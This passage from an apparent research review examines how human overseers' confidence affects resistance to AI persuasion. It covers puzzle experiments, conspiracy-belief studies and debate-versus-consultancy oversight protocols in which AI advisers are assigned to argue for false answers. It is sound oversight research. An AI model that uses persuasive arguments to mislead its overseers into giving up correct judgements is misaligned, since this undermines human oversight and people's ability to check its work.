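Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a warning may also become less effective as people get used to it. Participants in these experiments saw a warning once, shortly before a single conversation. A reviewer who sees the same banner above two hundred pieces of work a day may soon stop reading it. If she keeps reading it, she may lower her opinion of all two hundred by the same amount, which would not help her find the bad ones.

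A warning would be more useful if it led the reviewer to check the work. MIT Sloan recommends that organisations train employees to recognise AI's persuasion tactics and to validate its output outside the chat interface. For the canoe puzzle, the reviewer could put a stone in a plastic tub, float the tub in a sink, mark the water level, and then move the stone to the bottom of the sink. The water level would fall, and this result would not depend on the chatbot's honesty or on how confident she had been.

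## Experiments in which AI argues with people whose confidence was recorded

In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in each answer before an AI argued with them. These experiments can therefore show whether people who felt sure were more likely to keep a right answer, which the experiments on warnings cannot.

### How the puzzle experiments worked

Participants first answered 24 to 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They typically got about half right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser assigned to argue for one answer, and answered each question again afterwards. In the first four conversations, the adviser supported the participant's answer twice and opposed it twice. In the fifth, which provides the main results, it always opposed the participant's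 answer. The adviser succeeded if the participant finally chose the answer it argued for.

The four earlier conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, while others never did. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, which used psychology students, and GPT-5 in the fourth, which used American adults from an online panel.

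People rated their confidence on a slider where 0% meant having no idea. Halving a rating and adding 50 gives a rough chance of being right, so a rating of 21% means about a 60% chance and 95% means about 97.5%.

### How often confident people gave in

In the first two experiments, the final conversation was about a question the participant had felt very unsure of. Confidence in the answer averaged 21% in one experiment and 23% in the other. The AI persuaded the participant in 84% of these conversations.

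The third experiment was a much harder test for the AI. The final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI always argued for the wrong answer, so each success was a harmful update. It succeeded in 42% of conversations. Other participants saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer without reasons, and 17% of them switched.

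Confident people therefore resisted more, but two in five of them still gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted only 1.2 minutes and contained about six messages. A 97.5% chance of being right means odds of 39 to 1, and overturning those odds would take four independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Either participants gave the AI's arguments more weight than that, or they had never been as sure as they indicated on the slider.

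Some people would have changed their answers without hearing any argument. Jones and colleagues estimate this share as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the slider rating written as a fraction. Someone at 0 has no preference and so would switch half the time, while someone at 1 would never switch. The formula gives about 40% for the unsure participants and 3% for the confident ones. Among the remaining participants, the AI persuaded about 73% of the unsure and 40% of the confident.

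The same relationship appeared among participants within each experiment. Each additional ten points of confidence was associated with 11% lower odds of being persuaded in the first experiment and 21% to 24% lower odds in the others.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

To test whether confidence helps people choose between good and bad arguments, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI opposed the participant and the participant could not tell from its track record whether it was right. They used each participant's first conversation, before the AI had any record, and the final conversations in the three experiments where it argued for the truth about half the time. They then estimated how often the AI would succeed at different levels of participants' confidence.

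| Confidence before the conversation | Participant began with the right answer | Participant began with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

The column for right answers gives the harmful update rate, and the column for wrong answers gives the beneficial one. At 50% confidence, the two rates were practically equal, so the AI talked people out of right answers about as often as out of wrong ones. At 90%, the AI had a truth advantage of 17 percentage points, meaning it persuaded people more often when it argued for the true answer. This gap arose mostly because people who were right were harder to persuade when they were more confident, while confidence made much less difference among people who were wrong.

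This is the selective protection an overseer needs, but it is weak. Suppose a reviewer is right on 80% of the questions she answers with 90% confidence, and she yields at the rates in the table. If an AI system always argues for the wrong answer, she will keep her right answers only when she resists, and her accuracy will fall to 32%. If she had been only 50% confident, it would have fallen to 14%. If the system instead argues honestly for its own answers, is right 95% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of hers, her accuracy will rise from 80% to about 92%. Her accuracy therefore depends on her confidence, but it depends far more on the system's honesty and accuracy.

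The truth advantage also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, participants who received no feedback began with four questions on which they were very confident. When the AI disagreed with them in conversation, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. With one-line messages, it persuaded them 25% of the time if it was right and 32% if it was wrong. People who know something about a question can apparently use a conversation to find the weak points of a false argument, which they can't do when they see only a bare answer.

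Part of the protection came from the AI giving up. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together gave up in 8% of conversations in which they had to argue for a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. Without the 12 conversations in the pooled data in which the AI gave up, the overall truth advantage narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), although the effect of confidence on it gets slightly stronger. Overseers can't count on newer systems to back down, since GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, though this is partly because the researchers had by then dropped the questions on which the AI gave up most often.

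### Whether confidence was the cause

Jones and colleagues measured confidence but didn't randomly vary it, so knowledge may have been what protected confident people who were right. Among people who were wrong, the odds of persuasion changed little with confidence, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out an effect of confidence itself. The estimate for that group is consistent with both no effect and a fall of about 20% in the odds of persuasion for every ten points of confidence.

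Self-rated experience did not predict resistance, but someone can know a lot of physics without having thought about a specific problem involving canoes. Need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, was a better predictor. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. The difference is modest and, again, correlational.

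By selecting the answers people were surest of, the researchers partly selected ratings that happened to be unusually high. The same people would probably give somewhat lower ratings if asked again, even with no adviser. No group in these experiments answered again without advice, so we can't measure this drop directly.

When the AI agreed with participants in the opening conversations of the third experiment, their confidence in the shared answer still fell by an average of 8 points. Drift probably explains part of this fall, though some participants may have come to distrust the AI. When the AI disagreed, beliefs moved 53 points towards its answer, so drift can account for only a small part of the AI's success.

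Drift could also look like a truth advantage if people's confident wrong answers were less stable than their confident right ones. The one-line messages are evidence against this, because they gave people a chance to change their minds but no argument, and people who were wrong did not switch more often than people who were right.

The pooled analysis also partly compares different experiments, because most of the low ratings come from the final questions in the first two experiments and most of the high ones come from elsewhere. But the truth advantage still grew with confidence in first conversations alone (*p* = 0.028), and there was a similar but non-significant trend in final conversations alone (*p* = 0.083). Jones and colleagues had not planned the pooled analysis in advance. In their planned tests, the first experiment found no truth advantage among unsure people and the fourth found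 one among confident people, which is consistent with the pooled result.

### What feedback changed

People who learned the correct answer after each conversation took the AI's record into account. In the first experiment, an AI adviser that had been right four times persuaded 95% of unsure participants in the final conversation, compared with 61% for one that had been wrong four times. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the adviser's record made almost no difference (90% and 89%).

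The third experiment repeated this comparison with people who were confident and right. The table shows how many of them gave up their answer in the final conversation or after the final message.

| Feedback | AI's record | After a conversation | After a one-line message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right four times | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Wrong four times | 21% | 6% |
| No | Right four times | 38% | 19% |
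| No | Wrong four times | 48% | 16% |

Jones and colleagues found that feedback protected people well against an adviser that had always been wrong. The adviser's success rate was 21%, not significantly above what they would expect by chance. But feedback made people more vulnerable to an adviser that had been right and then argued for something false. Two thirds of these people gave up a correct answer in which they had been 95% confident.

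Switching to the adviser's answer is more reasonable than it seems. The participant had answered at least four of the opening questions confidently, and the opening set included two of these that she got right and two that she got wrong. If she saw the correct answers, she could learn that her confident answers to these puzzles were right only half the time, while the adviser had been right every time. A common rule for short track records adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which would give the adviser a five in six chance of being right again. If she trusts both patterns, she should switch. She had no way to know that on the final question her confident answer was right and the adviser was wrong.

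An overseer could face the same problem with a system that is reliable only on work she can check. Feedback on that work would teach her to trust the system on work she can't check. The feedback is useful only if it covers the kind of question on which the system might mislead her.

Without feedback, participants partly recognized bad advice but did not go on to discount the adviser that gave it. In the opening conversations of the second experiment, the always-wrong adviser won over only 53% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 83% for the always-right one. Participants also rated it as wrong more often. But in the final conversation, on a question they felt unsure about, they followed both advisers equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

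The design may have made that conclusion harder to reach than it would be at work. Each adviser, whether always right or always wrong, agreed with two of the participant's confident answers and disagreed with two, so participants could not judge an adviser by how often it disagreed with them. A reviewer at work might be right on 80% of her confident answers. An always-wrong system would contradict 80% of those answers and an always-right one only 20%, so she could learn a good deal about the system by counting disagreements. Well-calibrated confidence would then help her even on questions where she has no idea of the answer, because she could use what she had learned to decide whether to believe the system.

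### Human and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, who had to argue for an assigned answer whether they believed it or not. Nobody told the people receiving advice which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly. Everyone received feedback, and the average confidence on the final question was 90%.

| Adviser | Won over people who began with the wrong answer | Won over people who began with the right answer |
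|---|---|---|
| AI | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% |

The AI was more persuasive than people whether it argued for the truth or for falsehoods, but its advantage was larger for falsehoods. At these rates, someone who starts out right half the time would be right 66% of the time after talking with a person, but only 57.5% of the time after talking with the AI. However, the AI and the human persuaders did not differ significantly in how much more persuasive they were when arguing for the truth than for falsehoods (*p* = 0.27), so the comparison is only suggestive.

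Human advisers seem to have had trouble arguing for things they didn't believe. When they had to defend a false answer, they succeeded 26% of the time if they had rejected it in the opening survey and 43% of the time if they had chosen it. When they argued for the true answer, they succeeded about as often whether or not they had known it beforehand (55% and 57%), which suggests that a true answer is easier to defend even for someone who had got it wrong.

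We can't make the same comparison for the AI. It would have answered most of these questions correctly if asked normally, so when it argued for the truth, it was usually also arguing for its own view. Its advantage when arguing for the truth may exist because the truth is easier to defend, or because the model is better at defending its own view. If the second explanation is right, a confident overseer would have less protection against a system that is sincerely mistaken.

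A good track record made the AI more persuasive but had no significant effect for human advisers. An AI that had been right four times persuaded over 90% of people in the final conversation, compared with 55% for one that had been right twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suspect that the human advisers often explained correct answers poorly and so got little credit for them. Some of their explanations were false, such as a claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

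The participants may also have resisted human advisers more actively. They openly disagreed in 39% of conversations with a person and 29% of conversations with an AI. The comparison is loose because the AI figure covers all four experiments, but it fits Tomaino's finding that people argue back less against AI.

### Initial belief and the AI's tone

The puzzle experiments used conversations with an adviser that was often wrong. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) studied a more ordinary situation, in which people read a single AI reply. Its 304 American participants rated each of 12 factual claims and 12 statements of opinion before and after reading the AI's reply to it. They used a slider that ran from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100% (certainly true, or complete agreement) and did not allow exactly 50%.

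People with stronger initial beliefs switched sides less often and moved less towards the AI's view. On the factual claims, the AI was always right, so anyone who disagreed with it and held firm kept a wrong answer. Participants' average accuracy rose from 63% to 80%, so they must have corrected at least 45% of their initial mistakes. People who were surest of their mistakes were presumably the least likely to correct them, although Wu and colleagues report the effect of belief strength for facts and opinions together.

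This seems to conflict with the pooled puzzle result, in which confidence made little difference to people who were wrong, but differences between the studies could explain it. Wu and colleagues' participants couldn't question the AI, and a confident person may find a short reply easy to ignore. Their analysis also included opinions, and holding an opinion firmly is not a mistake. The safest interpretation is that the puzzle experiments understate how often confident people will keep their errors when nobody argues with them at length.

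The researchers also varied how confident the AI sounded, without changing what it said. Hedged replies included phrases such as "I'm not sure", emphatic ones included words such as "undoubtedly", and neutral ones had neither. Each participant saw all three versions across different claims, so this part of the study can show cause and effect.

| Tone of the reply | Average movement towards the AI's view (points) |
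|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 |
| Neutral | 15.6 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 |

Neutral replies also made people switch sides more often than hedged ones did, while emphatic replies had no significant effect on switching. Tone and the amount of detail (the number of facts, statistics and sources) made more difference to people with weak initial beliefs. An unsure overseer therefore seems to be more affected than a confident one by how a system presents its answer, which need not depend on whether the answer is right.

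Participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases, more often when they were initially unsure. Some people who appeared to resist the AI had misunderstood it. If only final answers are recorded, such a misunderstanding looks like independence when the AI was wrong and stubbornness when it was right.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

AI can change beliefs that people care about, such as conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an AI argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Belief also fell among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Evidently, people who are confident and wrong can be open to correction, much as in the puzzle experiments. But the AI argued only against the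 theories, so the study couldn't show whether equally confident people would resist being misled.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI arguing for a theory was usually arguing for a falsehood.

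| AI model | Increase in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Decrease in belief when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, limited to accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The truth had no consistent advantage except when GPT-4o had to stick to accurate arguments. This agrees with the puzzle experiments, where people with little confidence were about equally easy to move in either direction. The agreement is useful because the two studies share few weaknesses. Costello and colleagues took people in the middle and assigned the direction of persuasion at random, so they didn't have to compare people who were already right with people who were already wrong, two groups that may differ in many other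 ways.

Because the study excluded everyone with a firm view, it doesn't show what happens to people who are sure. Somebody at 50 has no answer to give up, so the changes in the study are not quite harmful or beneficial updates. The researchers name firm believers and sceptics as the groups to study next.

Large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, which the averages don't show. In the experiment with the altered GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Misleading arguments made many people think the theory might have some truth to it, while accurate ones led a smaller number to abandon it. Either kind of change could affect an overseer who has to approve or reject something, because even a small shift can reverse the decision of someone who is nearly undecided.

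Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. When GPT-4o was limited to accurate arguments, it also sometimes ended up arguing against the theory, but it still increased belief when it did as instructed. Across the first three experiments, the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 5 to 12 points, so checking each statement separately would not have protected these participants.

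Costello and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted who would resist. For each person, they estimated the gap between how belief would change if the AI argued for the theory and if it argued against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI and people with more education moved less. Political views, religiosity and age did not reliably predict movement. As with warnings, what people think of the source may matter as well as how sure they are of the answer. The frequent users may have learned from experience to discount AI, or they may already have differed from other participants in ways that made them harder to persuade.

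Many of the misled participants were easy to correct. After the conversation, they learned that the AI might have deceived them, and a second AI corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging if someone discovers the deception, but it is also further evidence that beliefs that moved easily once will move easily again.

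In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for the theory, the proportion rose by about 9 points, which was not statistically significant, although private belief rose by more than 20 points on the scale. People seem to have been more careful about what they would say in public than about what they came to believe. Overseers who must sign approvals might be similarly cautious, but nobody in these experiments had to approve anything, and the posts were hypothetical.

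## Experiments with people judging AI advisers and AI debates

In the persuasion experiments so far, people mostly faced one AI system at a time, and nobody pointed out what it had left out. One proposal for improving oversight is to have a second system point out these omissions by arguing for the opposite answer. Researchers test this idea by comparing consultancy with debate, and several have recorded how confident the human judges were.

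### How consultancy and debate work

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for measuring what debate adds. In consultancy, the judge first sees a question with two possible answers and says how likely each one is. The researchers randomly assign one answer to an adviser, so the adviser argues for the right answer half of the time, and the judge doesn't know when. The adviser makes its case, the judge asks questions or raises doubts, and the adviser replies. After a few rounds, the judge gives a final answer and a confidence level. A debate works the same way, except that two advisers defend the two answers and each can attack the other's case.

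Consultancy imitates how training a chatbot on raters' judgments could go wrong. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, the training rewards the model for being convincing. An adviser defending a wrong answer represents the worst result of such training. Real chatbots are right much more than half of the time, but an even split between right and wrong answers is useful in an experiment because a judge who always agrees with the adviser will be right only 50% of the time. Debate should help if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

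The questions in these first experiments were about science-fiction stories that the advisers had read and the judges hadn't. Advisers could support their claims with short quotations. When skilled human debaters were the advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Human consultants who had to defend a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges' accuracy was similar in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

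*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer result with a later version of GPT-4. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. In tests with AI models as judges, this lowered accuracy in consultancies but raised it in debates, where it helped the adviser defending the right answer more than the one defending the wrong answer.

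These judges began without opinions to protect. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's initial probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%. The experiments can still show whether a judge's final confidence is a good guide to accuracy. The researchers scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who says 50% scores −1, and one who says 95% and is wrong scores −4.3. Even with this incentive against overconfidence, judges who were at least 95% confident after debates between humans were right only 88% of the time.

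Judges' confidence was more informative in Khan and colleagues' study. When the researchers discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. The discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. The judges were underconfident overall, but the researchers had selected these 21 people from a group of 30 for their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations. The confidence scale also stopped at 95%, which left little room for overconfidence at the top.

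### Starting confidence with one adviser and with two

Rahman and colleagues used COVID-19 claims because many people already have opinions about them. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks do. Of the 68 American judges, half held mainstream views and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. GPT-4o, which was told that winning mattered more than complete honesty, played the advisers and could cite both reliable and unreliable web sources. Judges called each claim true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, took part in three rounds of discussion and then answered again.

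There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows how often judges gave up a right answer (a harmful update) or corrected a wrong one (a beneficial update).

| Starting confidence | Harmful, consultancy | Beneficial, consultancy | Harmful, debate | Beneficial, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 40.7% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 61.5% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 35.6% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 50.0% |
| High (70–100) | 26.7% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 33.3% |

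With one adviser, confident judges gave up about a third fewer of their right answers than unsure judges did, but they also corrected about a fifth fewer of their wrong ones. This is the weaker kind of protection, in which both rates fall but the rate of giving up right answers falls further. In debates, confidence seems to have given no protection. Unsure judges already kept nearly all their right answers, and confident judges differed mainly in correcting far fewer mistakes.

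The paper tests only for differences between debate and consultancy at the same level of confidence, not for differences between confident and unsure judges. Harmful updates were significantly rarer in debates at all three levels, while beneficial updates did not differ significantly at any level. The published percentages are enough to work out the number of sessions behind each rate, which allows a rough comparison of confident and unsure judges. With one adviser, unsure judges gave up 11 of 27 right answers and confident judges gave up 43 of 161, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.14), as could the difference in beneficial updates (*p* ≈ 0.29). In debates, unsure judges made beneficial updates in 16 of 26 cases and confident judges in 23 of 69. That difference is harder to put down to chance (*p* ≈ 0.01), although this calculation ignores that each judge took part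 in several sessions.

The drop in harmful updates with one adviser is still plausible, because confident people were also harder to persuade in the one-to-one conversations that Jones and colleagues studied.

### When advice is worth hearing

Confident judges can resist bad advice better than unsure ones and still lose more by listening, because they have more right answers to lose. With *h* and *b* again standing for the harmful and beneficial update rates, the accuracy formula in the first section implies that advice helps only if the judge's starting accuracy is below

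*b*/(*h* + *b*).

For confident judges with one adviser, this break-even point is 41.9/(26.7 + 41.9), or 61%. The final accuracies in the table below come from Rahman and colleagues. The break-even points and starting accuracies are calculated from their published rates.

| Arrangement | Starting confidence | Break-even point | Starting accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Low | 57% | 49% | 56% |
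| Consultancy | Moderate | 57% | 55% | 56% |
| Consultancy | High | 61% | 68% | 63% |
| Debate | Low | 84% | 57% | 77% |
| Debate | Moderate | 71% | 56% | 67% |
| Debate | High | 72% | 70% | 71% |

The calculated starting accuracies average 61.4% for consultancy and 63.2% for debate, exactly as the paper reports.

Accuracy fell only among confident judges in consultancy, by about five points. They started well above the break-even point for consultancy, so they would have done better to ignore the adviser. The fall is small enough to be chance, since these judges lost 43 right answers and corrected 31 wrong ones. Unsure judges gave up two fifths of their right answers after the same kind of advice, but they still gained about seven points because about half of their answers had been wrong to begin with. In debates, confident judges started just below the break-even point and gained about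 one point, while unsure judges gained 20.

Judges who gave ratings below 40 were initially correct about half the time, so they probably used the low end of the scale to mean they were guessing.

Across all levels of confidence, judges gave up 31% of their right answers after a consultancy and 15% after a debate, but corrected about 45% of their wrong answers after either. Unlike confidence, adding an opponent therefore reduced harmful updates without reducing beneficial ones.

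Some of this advantage may be due to differences between the judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Greater care in reading arguments might explain the difference, but greater knowledge of COVID-19 is unlikely to, because the debate judges weren't much more accurate before the discussions.

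### Agreement, prior views and calibration

The harmful and beneficial rates for consultancy combine cases where the adviser argued for what the judge already believed, which were about half of the total, with cases where it did not. The next table separates them.

| What the adviser argued for | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the judge's answer | 50.7% | 74.7% |
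| The judge's own answer | 10.4% | 18.9% |

When the adviser disagreed with the judge, true arguments persuaded the judge 24 percentage points more often than false ones. But judges still gave up half of their right answers when faced with false arguments. Some judges also abandoned answers that the adviser was defending, more often when those answers were wrong. A poor defence may have made them suspicious, or people may be less settled on answers they got wrong.

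With a single adviser, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, while that of sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. When the adviser wrongly disagreed with them, mainstream judges gave up 60.5% of their right answers and sceptics gave up 39.1%. When it rightly disagreed, mainstream judges and sceptics corrected similar shares of their mistakes (77.5% and 72.1%). Greater suspicion of AI advisers may not explain why sceptics kept more of their right answers, since one would expect it to make them resist true arguments more as well. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The analysis of whether prior views changed the benefit of debate was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

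Holding the mainstream view of the pandemic didn't make judges much better at assessing particular claims about it. A person can be right that masks work without knowing how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. An expert reviewer could likewise mistake her general confidence in a subject for knowledge of the detail she has to check.

Consultancy also made judges less well calibrated. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, rose from 0.266 before the consultancies to 0.335 afterwards, while in the debates it fell from 0.272 to 0.231. Always saying 50%, which conveys no information, would score 0.25. The judges' stated confidence was considerably worse than that after a consultancy and slightly better after a debate. The odd use of the low end of the scale makes all four scores look worse than they should, but it is less likely to explain why the scores worsened with consultancy and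 improved with debate.

### Debates on unfamiliar topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with 507 people. Each person judged only one question, so the debate judges had not already practised on consultancies. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. For example, participants had to say whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded early research before deciding the flights weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers.

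Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

The debate group started with more wrong answers, so it had more to correct. Comparing harmful and beneficial update rates removes this advantage. The rates in the table are calculated from the two papers' published figures.

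| Study | Arrangement | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 15% | 45% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 11% | 35% |

Although the two studies used different topics, models and judges, people in both abandoned right answers far less often in debates than in consultancies. In the newer study, they may also have corrected slightly fewer wrong answers in debates. At these rates, debate would improve the accuracy of people who start out right less than about 77% of the time, while consultancy would help only those who start below 48%.

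Carro and colleagues may have made the debates easier to judge by requiring each debater to stick to a general position as well as a specific one. In the aviation example, the debater with the false answer had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which the opponent could rebut by mentioning Concorde. A real system defending a mistake could choose a position that was harder to rebut. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

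People who already held the wrong general position improved the most, from 20% to 44% correct, but most were still wrong after the debate. Those who held the right one went from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant by itself.

The researchers also compared people with low and high confidence before the debate, splitting them at 50, at 70 and at the median. Less confident people gained about 4 to 5 percentage points more under every split, but none of these differences was significant (all *p* > 0.15). The COVID-19 debates showed a larger gap in the same direction. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a possible parallel with AI judges, in which an extra round of debate helped a deliberately weakened judge but not a standard one. A judge who can't work out the answer alone has more to gain from the arguments, and low confidence may just be a sign of being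 in that position.

### Using confidence after a debate

Confidence might also help overseers decide which verdicts to accept after the arguments end. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. These figures imply that the other verdicts were right about 56% of the time.

An organisation could use this by accepting confident approvals and sending the rest to another reviewer. In this experiment, it would have passed on nearly three quarters of the decisions, and a quarter of the decisions it accepted would still have been wrong. The science-fiction debates did much better, with 94% accuracy on 65% of the questions. Those judges had been trained and selected, and could rely on quotations that the software had checked against the story.

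Another option is confidence-weighted voting, in which several people judge the same debate and each vote counts in proportion to the voter's confidence. Suppose two reviewers call a claim false with confidence ratings of 40 and 45, and a third calls it true with a rating of 95. A simple majority would reject the claim, but the weighted vote would accept it by 95 to 85. This works well if confident people are right more often, but it can let one confident person who has been fooled outvote others who are right.

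To test it, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate separately. Weighted votes were right 45.8% of the time when based on answers from before the debate and 65.3% when based on answers from after it. Simple majority votes were right 43.1% and 62.5% of the time. Both increases were significant, but they measure the effect of the debate. Weighting the votes after the debate improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, or two groups out of 72.

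Voting itself didn't help much either. If three people are each right 61.3% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority should be right about 67% of the time. The majority was actually right 62.5% of the time, which suggests that people who read the same debate tended to make the same mistakes. Reviewers who all rely on one AI system's account of a problem would also tend to share mistakes, and weighting their votes by confidence can't fix this if the account has made them all confident.

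When small groups of people discussed a debate in a chat room, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy was practically unchanged, at 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. An organisation that used a fixed confidence threshold to approve decisions would approve more of them after such a discussion, even though the decisions would be no more reliable.

### Advisers that are usually right

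In consultancy, the adviser is wrong half of the time, which is artificial and greatly affects the break-even calculation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied an arrangement closer to everyday oversight. The AI gave its own answers, which were right 75% of the time, and the judges knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The question is whether people can do better than the 75% they would get by accepting every answer.

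In the first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave an answer, talked with an early OpenAI model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done even better by always agreeing with the AI.

The COVID-19 results would have predicted this. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time, its mistakes are independent of the judges' mistakes, and judges respond at the rates Rahman and colleagues found when the adviser agreed or disagreed with them. Judges would then give up 20% of their right answers and correct 61% of their wrong ones, so someone who started at 55% accuracy would end at 71%. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that people respond to arguments in much the same way whether the adviser is usually right or right half of the time. Advice from the better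 adviser stops helping once a judge's own accuracy reaches 75%, compared with about 60% for an adviser that is right half of the time. A confident reviewer who is right 68% of the time should therefore listen to the better adviser and ignore the worse one, if she can tell which she has.

Recchia and colleagues also tested a defence. Half of the participants read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation. This made them more cautious about the AI's own answer. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 3 on average, compared with about 5 for the other participants. In an unplanned analysis, people who read both arguments were more often right when the AI was wrong. But the AI was right three times out of four, so being more cautious also risked rejecting correct answers. Overall, those who read the arguments were not significantly more accurate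 (73% compared with 69%), and they were less well calibrated.

Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 conversations in which the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by asking about it in different ways. In another 20, the AI changed its answer and argued for the right one. Both would probably happen less with a more capable system, since it would contradict itself less often.

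In the second study, researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written. The checklists didn't help, as people with one were right 73% of the time and people without one 74%. In the first wave of participants, the checklists significantly lowered accuracy.

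One of the lists shows why such advice can fail. The question was which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". One suggestion was to check the meanings of the two words that differed, which would settle the matter. Another was to check the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which was identical in both sentences. Confirming that phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change a reviewer's confidence. If she counts it in the AI's favour, she will become more confident in the AI's answer without learning anything about whether it is right.

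Something similar may have happened in a larger experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Participants were more confident in the AI's answers after doing research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. This happened even in the second wave, when they were offered a $15 bonus for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, meaning that people took support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. But online sources may also have pointed towards the wrong answer on some of these questions, which would have misled anyone. Ten other people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and were right 73% of the time. The two best of them outperformed all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but the group was too small to establish which explanation is better.

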